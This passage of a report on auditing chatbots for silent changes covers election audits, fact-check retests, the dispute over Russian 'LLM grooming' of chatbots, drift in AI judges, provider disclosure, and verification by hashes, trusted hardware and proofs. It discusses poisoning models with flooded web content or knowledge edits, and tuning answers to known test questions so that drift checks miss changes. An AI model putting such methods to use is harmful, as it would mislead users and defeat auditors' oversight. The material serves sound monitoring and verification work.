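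The team sorted its questions by what could change the answer. Endogenous questions concern things the campaign should not affect, such as the date of the election or a candidate's voting record before 2024. If those answers change, the model has probably changed. Answers to exogenous questions, such as which candidate voters trust most on the economy, may change because of the model or because of events in the world. Another 32 questions served as a baseline and covered subjects unrelated to the election, such as maths and medicine. An audit of settled facts would use almost only endogenous questions, so its results would be easier to interpret than those of an election audit.

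To compare thousands of free-form answers, the team converted each into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then measured how far each day's embedding $e_t$ was from $\bar e$, the average embedding for the same question and model over the whole period:

$$d_t=1-\frac{e_t\cdot\bar e}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert\bar e\rVert}$$

This cosine distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. A plot of its daily average over a category of questions should show a jump when a model's answers change permanently.

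The average over the whole period is an awkward reference point, however, because it includes the answers from after the change. Suppose a model's answers change once, the old and new versions are 0.2 apart, and nothing else varies. How large the jump looks then depends on the date:

| Date of the change | Distance from the average before it | Distance from the average after it |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | 0.082 | 0.028 |
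| September 17 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| September 24 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| October 2 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

A change in the middle of the period is practically undetectable, because the old and new answers are equally far from their average. Gradual drift would look like a dip, with larger distances at the start and end than in the middle. Measuring the distance from the first week's answers would avoid both problems, and anyone can still do this because the team has published every response.

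Embeddings are also more sensitive to wording than to facts. An answer that credits Doss with the Kessel Bridge would probably have nearly the same embedding as one that credits Marent. But if a chatbot started opening its answers with an apology, thousands of embeddings could shift at once.

### A step that rival companies share

Cen and colleagues identify three step changes, or sudden jumps, in the data. Only the one on October 2 has a known cause. The team requested GPT-4o through an alias, and OpenAI switched that alias from a May snapshot to an August one between October 2 and 3. This step change appears only in GPT-4o, as expected from a change to that model alone, so the method can detect at least one real update.

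The step on September 3 appears in several Claude and GPT models, most clearly in their answers about predictions and exit polls. Before that day, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to forecast the vote, it typically wrote "It's not possible to accurately predict". Afterwards it tended to begin "I apologize, but I cannot predict", though the rest of the answer barely changed.

An unannounced update would be the obvious explanation if only one company's models had changed, but Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had to change several models on the same day. They may have done so, since both had reason to adjust their election safeguards two months before the vote, and Cen and colleagues suggest that some steps may be responses to political events. But the team requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a snapshot name from June 2024, so its weights should have stayed the same. Any change on Anthropic's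 side would probably have been in the software around the model.

The audit's own software could also have caused the step on September 3. The name the team used to request Perplexity's model changed that day, so the team's settings were evidently not constant. If somebody altered another setting at the same time, such as the instruction to answer in 100 words or fewer, models from different companies would have shifted together. The search-equipped GPT-4o, which the team queried through different software, showed a step on October 2 but none on September 3, which fits a change in the software that the other models shared.

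However, a change in that software should also have affected answers about the election process and answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and neither set shows a visible step. Gemini's answers varied so much from day to day that a small step could easily be lost among them, and the published results don't settle the matter.

The step on September 24 is just as obscure. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it affected exogenous questions but not endogenous ones. In one forecast, a remark about Kamala Harris's "net unfavorable rating" became one about "the challenges she faces in public perception". A reader might well find the second remark kinder to Harris, but neither contains a factual error.

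A control could separate the two explanations in future audits. The auditor would run an open model on their own computer, never update it, and send it the same questions through the same software. If the step also appears in this model's answers, no provider can have caused it.

To save money, the team cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and the search-equipped models often used those tokens to restate the question. Cen and colleagues think this may have hidden changes in the search-equipped Claude. It may also have produced a false jump in the results for the search-equipped GPT-4o in mid-October, when more of its answers broke off early.

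They could not explain why answers varied from day to day at temperature zero. They ruled out randomness within the models because of that setting, but this conclusion was too strong, since the batching effect that Thinking Machines later demonstrated could account for at least some of the variation.

### What an API audit leaves out

Most people use language models through chatbots, which have hidden instructions, search tools and memory that an API audit leaves out. Cen and colleagues considered auditing chatbots but decided against it because usage limits made asking 12,000 questions impractical. The team would also have needed new accounts every day, since the chatbots kept earlier questions in memory.

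Their data do suggest that answers depend on who asks. GPT-4o answered differently when a user claimed to be a Republican or a Democrat, and these answers also differed from those it gave people who mentioned their ethnicity or gender. Factual accuracy can depend on the user as well. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes an MIT study that placed short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model were all less accurate when the biography suggested little education, and the largest drop was for users who were also not native English speakers. These models are now several generations old, so the measured effect sizes are out of date, but an audit using a single account with no user details would miss any such effect in a current model too.

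CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, avoided the problem by auditing real accounts. From October 31 to November 3, just before the 2026 midterm elections, its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. The extension asked each question four times per account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

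Asking twice under each setting shows how much the answers vary by chance. The researchers measured the distance between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the typical distance between two answers under the same setting. The tests for changed endpoints use the same logic.

Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The ratings of two answers were about 0.1 points (0.12 standard deviations) further apart when their memory settings differed than when they were the same. This was a 20% increase over chance variation, so two answers with the same setting must typically have been about half a point apart. The effect was largest for questions about local election news, where 38% of pairs with different memory settings were at least a point apart, compared with 24% of pairs with the same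 setting.

Answers with memory also moved toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. They were at least a point closer to the user's side in 19% of cases and at least a point further away in 14%, while the rest moved by less than a point. The shift for Republicans was not statistically clear on its own. In a check that did not depend on AI judges, the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% with memory on.

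An effect this small could not be detected in one person's chat history. The researchers found it by comparing each user's answers with memory on and off over many questions. The same design would suit an audit of settled facts. If ChatGPT credited Doss only for users whose past chats mentioned a certain town, accounts from that town would give different answers with memory on and off. But some differences between users would remain even with memory off. The Princeton researchers note that the model can often still see a user's full name and rough location.

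### The week after the election

The researchers repeated the audit from November 11 to 14 with 167 users from the same five states. According to Princeton CITP, ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%) to people who wanted voting advice, up from 2 of 576 (0.3%) before the election. Chance can't plausibly explain the rise, even if answers to the same question tend to be similar. Personalisation doesn't explain it either, because 17 of the 34 answers came with memory on and 17 with it off.

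The sources changed even more. The share of voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works fell from 78% before the vote to zero a week after it. Democracy Works is a nonprofit that compiles official voting information, and OpenAI had built its data into ChatGPT for the midterms. The share of all answers that cited Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, fell from 38% to 10%. The average voting-advice answer also shrank, from 506 words to 377.

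The researchers changed the question after the election, so the new answers may not mean that OpenAI relaxed a safeguard. Before the election, a participant asked "Who should I vote for in the Senate race in Texas?", and afterwards "Who should I have voted for". A rule against endorsements may apply only to votes that people can still cast, in which case the model would have given the new answers without anyone at OpenAI changing anything. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart, or show that the missing source caused the new advice.

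A control question asked in both rounds, such as whom participants should have voted for in 2024, could have helped because neither its wording nor the status of that election would have changed. If ChatGPT had then named more candidates in the second round, the increase would have pointed to a change in ChatGPT. Auditors of settled facts can avoid this problem because they can keep the same wording throughout, as with a question about the Kessel Bridge.

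Both Princeton reports are preliminary, and the numbers may change as the researchers refine their methods. The disappearance of Democracy Works from the citations is probably the most solid finding, because the change is very large and counting citations doesn't require judging what an answer means.

### Asking again after a correction

Since February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has tested whether chatbots stop giving a wrong answer after someone publishes a correction. Its reporters ask several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutrally worded question about a claim shortly before publishing an article on it, then ask again afterwards.

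In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models mistook an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight for a real photo, and all of those gave the right answer after the fact check appeared. The models corrected other errors less consistently. After a fact check about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used it and changed their answers, while two other Gemini models kept making false claims. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

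When a model cites the fact check in its new answer, the correction very likely had an effect. Otherwise the evidence is weaker, because other websites may have debunked the same claim in the meantime. Full Fact also requested Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5 without specifying a version, so the model could have changed between the two questions. Asking twice, on the same schedule, about a few errors that nobody had yet corrected would show how often answers improve without a correction.

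OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested models through an API and not the products most people use. Google added that it had retested the same claims on Gemini's website and got answers that consistently debunked them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the corrections were already online, so the results are little evidence of what users read on the day a rumour spread.

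OpenAI replied similarly to a July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos, according to lasi.lv's *Pētījums*. The company said that the model tested had been available only through the API and was no longer in use. Such objections are fair but hard for outsiders to meet. Auditing the public chatbot takes hundreds of volunteers or accounts, and the provider has often replaced the model by the time a study comes out.

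### The dispute over the Pravda network

Repeated audits have also been central to an argument about whether Russia has changed what chatbots say. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. French investigators exposed it in February 2024, and it published 3.6 million articles that year. It attracts so few human readers that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suspected the articles were meant for machines. The group used the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with false stories so that language models learn them in training or find them through search.

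In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022. Sadeghi and Blachez took the result as proof of deliberate infiltration.

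Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the number and the explanation. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. For their own audit, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern on a single day in April 2025. They ran four separate sessions per chatbot in each city and coded all 416 answers by hand.

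Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Of the other 30 that cited a Pravda site, two-thirds included a warning that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but a third treated the site as one source among "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, the network's sites should have been cited in answers to all kinds of questions.

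This argument is weaker than it looks, because flooding the web with false stories works best where nobody else has written about the subject, so citations on narrow topics fit both explanations. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, popular or not, and doesn't seem to seek out gaps in coverage. That is evidence about the network's strategy, but a user who asks about Armenia will read the same answer either way. They also describe the study as preliminary. Its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and a different 13 could have given quite different percentages.

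Later audits found rates from one-sixth to more than two-thirds, depending largely on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on known data voids. Demos tested five models on 50 stories from a website under EU sanctions. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga asked four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election and counted the sources in the answers.

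| Audit | Questions about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Broad and narrow Kremlin claims | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Demos, as reported by lasi.lv | 50 stories from one sanctioned site | Using the site in a way that could spread its claims | 16.6% |
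| GDI | Known data voids | Repeating a contested claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election, asked in Russian | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% |

None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users read propaganda, and a rise from one row to another doesn't show a trend. Finding a trend would require repeating one of the audits with the same questions and definition.

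American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate how many Russian-influenced answers chatbots give ordinary users in the EU. The group multiplied the number of people in each EU country who get news from chatbots by Ukraine's share of Google searches and by the average number of prompts per visit. It then assumed that 18% of the answers were Russian-influenced, a rate it took from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). The result is about 504,000 such answers a month, which the group considers conservative because it counts only one visit per person each month. But the 18% comes from questions that researchers chose, and the answers ISD looks for may not be false. ISD's *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) studied chatbots that surface Russian state media, which can include accurate reports.

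GDI's study comes closest to an experiment on the cause. Its researchers blocked 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's search results. These sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13). Perhaps the claims had already spread to sites not on the list. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that blocking known propaganda sites may not keep their claims out of the answers.

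### When the facts are right and the sources are not neutral

The Riga centre changed its account of its results within two months. In September 2026, its director, Jānis Sārts, said that someone had most likely poisoned language models deliberately before the Latvian election, according to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026). Russian influence was visible in about 40% of answers to questions in Russian but minimal in answers to questions in Latvian. A test in one other country had found nothing similar, which seemed to point to a campaign aimed at Latvia.

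The full report in November came to a different conclusion. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia and found no increase in hostile sources as the election approached, which a campaign aimed at the vote should have produced. Answers about Sweden's election the same year also cited hostile sources. These appeared in 20.9% of the Russian-language answers and, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, in at most 0.6% of those in Swedish, English, Arabic and Somali. The researchers concluded that the assistants' search tools tend to pick such sources when people ask in Russian, with or without a new campaign.

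In Latvia, the Pravda network, which both sides of the earlier dispute had focused on, accounted for only 44 of 4,531 hostile citations. The assistants more often cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and long-established Russian-language sites. These sources appeared most on well-documented subjects such as history and minority rights, so data voids can't explain most of the citations either.

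The wording of a question also made a large difference. When the question mentioned discrimination against Russian speakers, 80% of answers cited a hostile source, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights. An auditor who reworded the question between rounds could therefore record a change of 23 percentage points even if the provider had changed nothing.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the chatbots' answers generally factual, so most would have passed an audit that only checked facts. But readers could rarely tell where the information came from. Defence24 reports that only 42 of 773 answers that drew on certain Russian state media named the outlet in the main text.

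Accurate text can influence people through what it emphasises. In a *PNAS Nexus* study of AI-written history summaries, Shu, Karell and colleagues found that accurate but slanted text can move readers' opinions. A fact check would not flag such a summary because it contains no false sentences. The Princeton researchers similarly traced most of the slant in personalised answers to emphasis, since tone and the political leaning of the sources differed little.

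A list of questions with right and wrong answers covers only part of what can change in common knowledge. A chatbot could keep crediting Marent with the Kessel Bridge but begin to stress that Doss's firm supplied the steel, that Marent was often away and that some contemporaries had doubts. Each statement might be true. To notice the shift, an auditor would have to store full answers and record which people, events and sources they mention, in what order and at what length. These measures miss much of what a human reader would notice, but they can be compared consistently from year to year.

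### AI judges also change

Auditors increasingly use a language model to rate the answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. Cen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to turn free-form answers into scores, and the Princeton researchers used the two judges described above. An audit's measurements then depend on a model that somebody else can replace without telling the auditor.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong in both spring and autumn. In spring, the judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, so the auditor reports an error rate of 10.8%. By autumn, the judge's provider has updated it, and it now flags 95% of the wrong answers but also 5% of the right ones. The reported rate rises to 14%. With 2,000 answers per round, this increase would be statistically significant in a two-sample test, even though the chatbot's accuracy has not changed.

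The Princeton design protects its main result from this problem. The judges rated each question's four answers side by side, in shuffled order and without labels showing the memory setting, so any bias or change in the judges would affect answers with and without memory about equally. The comparison between the two rounds lacks this protection, but some news questions were the same in both rounds, and their average rating hardly moved, from −0.93 to −0.92. A substantial change in the judges would probably have shifted that average, unless a change in ChatGPT offset it.

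In those ratings, a score of −0.93 puts the average news answer almost a full point on the Democratic side. That may be because ChatGPT leans that way, or because the judges would place a neutral answer there. Differences between two sets of answers are therefore easier to trust than the position of either set on the scale.

A judge that relies on memory for settled facts may also share the chatbot's errors. If OpenAI's models came to credit Doss with the Kessel Bridge, a judge from OpenAI might mark that answer correct. Using judges from two companies makes this less likely, but both could have learned the error from the same web pages. The auditor should give the judge a reference answer, fixed when the audit began, and ask only whether the chatbot's answer agrees with it. When the answer is a surname, a text search can replace the judge.

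For longer answers, the auditor should keep the original text as well as the scores. Then the same judge can grade old and new answers on the same day, in random order and without dates. If the judge is an open model that the auditor runs from stored weights, nobody else can replace it between rounds. A few hundred answers graded by hand, about as many as Alyukov and colleagues coded themselves, would also help. The auditor can give these to the judge in every round to see whether the judge has changed before drawing conclusions about the chatbot.

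Repeating each question matters as much as grading the answers. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The answers ranged from a statement that no evidence supported the claim to an unqualified yes. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, repeated Gemini answers disagreed 17% of the time on whether a false claim was true, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. An audit that asked Gemini each question once in spring and once in autumn would have found many reversals, but most of them could have appeared even if both rounds had been run on the same afternoon.

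## Whether the model being served can be tied to a public record

If a chatbot used to credit Marent and now credits Doss, an auditor will want to know which model gave each answer. Developers publish a lot about their models, including system cards, which describe how a model behaved in tests. But these cards help the auditor only if they can be tied to the model that answers users today. For now, outsiders have to take the provider's word for that connection.

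Asking a model to identify itself doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) queried several open models about their identity, 500 times each. The answers gave the correct family and developer, but were right about size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A system prompt that described the model as Meta's Llama made even the family name unreliable. Writing style didn't distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy either, since classifiers trained on 10,000 samples from each version performed at about chance.

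### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined public disclosures for their Silent Updates Scorecard, part of an August 2026 preprint. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. They also assessed seven hosts, which serve other companies' models, on four further questions.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
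|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that users can request | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Notes on changes that affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
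| The name of the snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of the 7 with a chatbot |

Readers can't match the results in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card to a specific API snapshot from the card alone. The card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card which of them it tested.

Anthropic came closest to tying the model it serves to a public record. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its full model names has referred to one fixed snapshot, and the company says it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Outsiders also can't check that the API serves the named snapshot.

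One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence without rescoring the providers. In the text, four providers document changes in the behaviour of specific versions, but the score beside it is three out of nine, so the middle counts could easily be off by one. The zeros are more reliable, because one counterexample would refute each of them, and the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and software references for counterexamples. They had only public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means that outsiders can't confirm something, though the company may still keep good internal records.

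Hosting companies can also serve different versions of a model under the same name. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it stores a model's weights. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. An auditor could use such a gap to put new questions to an old model, though the host's copy may not behave exactly like the developer's.

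### Eleven models under one name

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the alias deepseek-chat one of the best public histories. The ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall counted run from DeepSeek-V2-0517 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025. DeepSeek replaced one of them, V3.1-Terminus, after only a week. An auditor who asked about the Kessel Bridge on the first of every month would have missed two of the ten versions. In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the alias to an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on July 24.

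DeepSeek gave each of these updates a name and a date, so none was strictly a silent update. An auditor who had saved the date with each answer could look up which version produced it. But the log can't show whether DeepSeek also changed anything between entries. The entries mostly report benchmark scores and new features, so an auditor can use them to decide when to repeat the factual questions, but not which answers to suspect.

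A version number in a name does not guarantee a fixed model either. The name deepseek-v4-flash first referred to a preview and then, starting July 31, to a model with further training. Since September 10, DeepSeek has sent requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

The July update changed the API but not the models in DeepSeek's app and website, so an API audit that week would have tested a model that app users didn't have. On October 17, DeepSeek moved the app and website to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 and published that version name. Abraham and Bucknall had found no such disclosure at any of the seven companies, though in the log DeepSeek tells programmers to request the model only through the alias deepseek-flash. In November, DeepSeek also opened the app's web search, page reading and safety checks to API customers, which should let auditors reproduce more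 of what app users see.

### Hashes and signatures

A content hash, a short string calculated from a file, can identify a model much more precisely than a name. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Anyone who downloads an open model can calculate its hash and compare it with the published value.

A digital signature on the hash also shows who published the file. If Meta signed its Llama models, a copy with one edited fact would fail the signature check, even if the edit was too subtle for any of the detectors described earlier. The check would not catch an edit that someone at Meta made before signing.

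Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each model it serves by a content hash. An evaluator can record the hash and later check that it hasn't changed, but has to trust that Replicate reports it correctly, because customers never hold the file on its server. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate the case when they conclude that an evaluator can verify that the served model is identical, bit for bit. Still, the hash prevents an honest host from accidentally replacing a model under the same identifier. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an auditor can test an earlier model with questions devised later.

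### Trusted hardware and proofs of computation

To verify what a server is running without trusting its operator, an auditor needs evidence the operator can't forge. One source is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded into it, then signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with the one on record.

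This could work for closed models too. The team that tests a model before release could record the attested hash, and anyone who used the model later could check that the hash matched, without either of them seeing the weights. That would supply the connection missing at all nine providers. This method would still require trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the software that passes replies from the chip to the user.

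Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware a promising way to prove which model is being served, if companies adopt it. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *IMMACULATE* that it slows Nvidia's H100 chip by about 20%. They add that only certain Nvidia hardware supports the technique for AI models, so companies that use other chips, such as Google's, would need a costly redesign.

Guo and colleagues propose a cryptographic alternative. The provider publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of hash that binds the provider to particular weights without revealing them. An auditor then sends ordinary-looking requests and, only after receiving the replies, asks the provider to prove that the committed model produced them. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without disclosing the weights, but it takes far too much computing power to use on every reply.

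Exact proofs are also difficult because rounding and batching make repeated answers differ. Guo and colleagues therefore have the server record the scores it gave to possible tokens and prove how far they are from the committed model's full-precision scores for the same text. Rounding alone produces small distances in a stable pattern, while substituting a cheaper model produces larger ones. In their tests, the system slowed the service by about 1%.

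The number of replies to check depends on how often the provider cheats. If it cheats on a share $\alpha$ of requests and each check of a false reply exposes it with probability $d$, the auditor needs

$$N=\frac{\log\eta}{\log(1-\alpha d)}$$

checks to reduce the chance of missing the fraud to $\eta$. In Guo and colleagues' example, $\alpha$ is 10%, $d$ is 1% and $\eta$ is 5%, which gives about 3,000 checks. If the provider altered only one conversation in 100,000, the same formula would give about 30 million.

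The method targets companies that cut costs. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude one that would use extra computing power to serve a different model. Someone who wants to change what people believe about a bridge need not fit either assumption. The auditor could include questions about the bridge among the audited requests. If the served model had switched to Doss, its scores for the two surnames would be far from the committed ones, so a few proofs should reveal the change.

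### Proofs about training data

A developer could also commit to its training data by publishing a single hash. It would hash every document, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash remained. The developer could then show anyone a document and prove that it was in that data without revealing the other documents. For the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's corpus, each proof would need only 32 hashes.

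To show that it had trained on the list, the developer would also have to save the weights at intervals during training and publish a hash of each saved version. An auditor with access to the data could then pick an interval at random, repeat the training on the listed documents, and check that the result came close to the next saved version. The two would rarely match exactly, because the order of calculations varies in training as well, so the auditor would have to accept small differences. A few unlisted documents might change the weights too little to be detected.

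Cost would limit these checks too. Repeating even 1% of a large training run is expensive, and if all the unlisted documents fell within one interval, the auditor would have only a 1% chance of choosing that interval.

If the checks succeeded, the auditor would know that the listed documents led to the released weights. They would still have to find the documents about the Kessel Bridge. The developer could easily prove that ten such documents were on the list, but it would be much harder to prove that the list contained no others.

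### What identical weights leave open

Two services can run identical weights and still answer differently. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, while OpenAI's own API does not. A new line in the system prompt could also make a chatbot credit Doss without changing the hash of its weights.

Providers could extend most of these techniques to the system prompt, which is also text that can be hashed. Retrieval is harder because search results change constantly and differ between questions. The provider would have to store the retrieved text with each answer and sign both. Memory is private and differs for each user, so only the user could reasonably check what the model had received.

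None of this shows that an answer is right, either. A model that credited Doss when it was released will pass every hash check for as long as the provider serves it.

### Terms of service

Without such proofs, outsiders have to test the models themselves, and some providers' contracts restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that could limit benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, although it had the highest percentage score for disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses that compete with their products, which a company could interpret to include benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

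The count of six is a strict reading, since a university that tests a chatbot's knowledge of history isn't building a rival product. OpenAI and Google gave credits to the researchers who audited their models during the 2024 election. Abraham and Bucknall's main example of enforcement involved a competitor. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among the concerns. But an auditor can't be sure how a company will interpret a vague clause after an embarrassing result, and losing access would cut a monitoring project short.

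Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, auditors might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a set period. But if auditors had to give notice before asking their questions, a dishonest provider could prepare for them, and a strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude firms that sell audits.

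### When a provider should have to report a change

Laws and codes often require companies to report a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how large that is. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers instead, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark results or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
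| Drift | A shift beyond a set threshold in outputs on a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computing budget | Record and disclose the change within a set period |

The component trigger would help most with changes to common knowledge, because it covers changes of any size. A single new line about the Kessel Bridge in the system prompt would trigger a report. But the list of components doesn't include the weights. An edit to the weights that changed one fact would leave benchmark scores unchanged and barely move the average over a large set of prompts, so the provider might not have to report it. Adding the weights to the list would make providers report these edits too.

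The drift trigger also needs a fixed baseline, which the proposal doesn't specify. Even with one, a provider that knows the test questions can keep the model's answers to them stable while its other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest replacing the questions regularly or giving trusted outsiders a private set. They expect either measure to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

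Both measures have drawbacks for an audit of settled facts. New questions have no baseline answers unless the auditor collected answers to a large reserve of questions at the start and used a different part of it each time. A private set is never completely private because the provider receives every question the auditor sends, so the auditor has to rely on the questions looking like those of other users.

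### What EU rules require after release

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, and to keep the documentation current. The voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which is separate from the code on labelling generated text, explains how to comply. Signatories commit to updating their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keeping the old documentation until ten years after the model's release.

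This record could be very useful to an investigator, but most of it isn't public. According to the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the code, businesses that build on the model receive the information intended for them without asking, while the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, has to request the information intended for it. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of it.

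The form also asks for evidence of a model's authenticity, where available. Dastra's copy gives two examples: a secure hash if the company distributes the model's files, and a web address if it offers the model as a service. A hash would identify the weights, but a web address shows only where to send questions. Many models can be served from one address, as the history of deepseek-chat shows.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, a model legally remains the same model however much its original provider changes it. The provider's duties continue after release, but a retrained model that credits Doss would not need its own entry, and the switch would probably not alter anything the form asks about.

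According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other companies that modify the model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that uses a knowledge edit to plant one false fact in an open model would need almost no computing power, so it would not take on those duties.

Stricter rules apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers of these models repeat the full risk assessment before they update a model's report. However, signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree that this part of the code is for providers of models, not of AI systems. It therefore covers a chatbot's system prompt and search tool indirectly at best, and it addresses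 systemic risks, which are far more serious than a wrong answer about a bridge.

Companies can also decline to sign the code of practice. Meta, which had the lowest score in the Silent Updates Scorecard, declined, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but the company has to show its compliance in another way.

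### Why providers don't report every change

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist their triggers because complying would be costly, expose them to more audits, and leave them less free to adjust a product quickly. Some companies could also reasonably object that a detailed description of a new safety filter would help people evade it, or that a system prompt contains work they don't want rivals to copy. A complete log might also be hard to use, because providers change hardware and software all the time, and an auditor looking for a changed fact would have to sort through many unrelated entries.

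Cost alone is not a very strong objection. Abraham and Bucknall point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to report and re-evaluate changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the content of a change than its date. A provider could attach to every reply an identifier that changes whenever the provider alters the weights, system prompt or filters, and could publish a hash of each new system prompt. Outsiders would then know when to repeat their questions. If the provider released the prompt a year later, outsiders could check it against the hash and see whether anyone had added a line about the Kessel Bridge.

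## Known incidents and how each was discovered

In 2025, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that one of their chatbots had given altered or faulty answers for a time. Users and testers noticed most of these problems, and none of the companies credits an outside audit with finding them.

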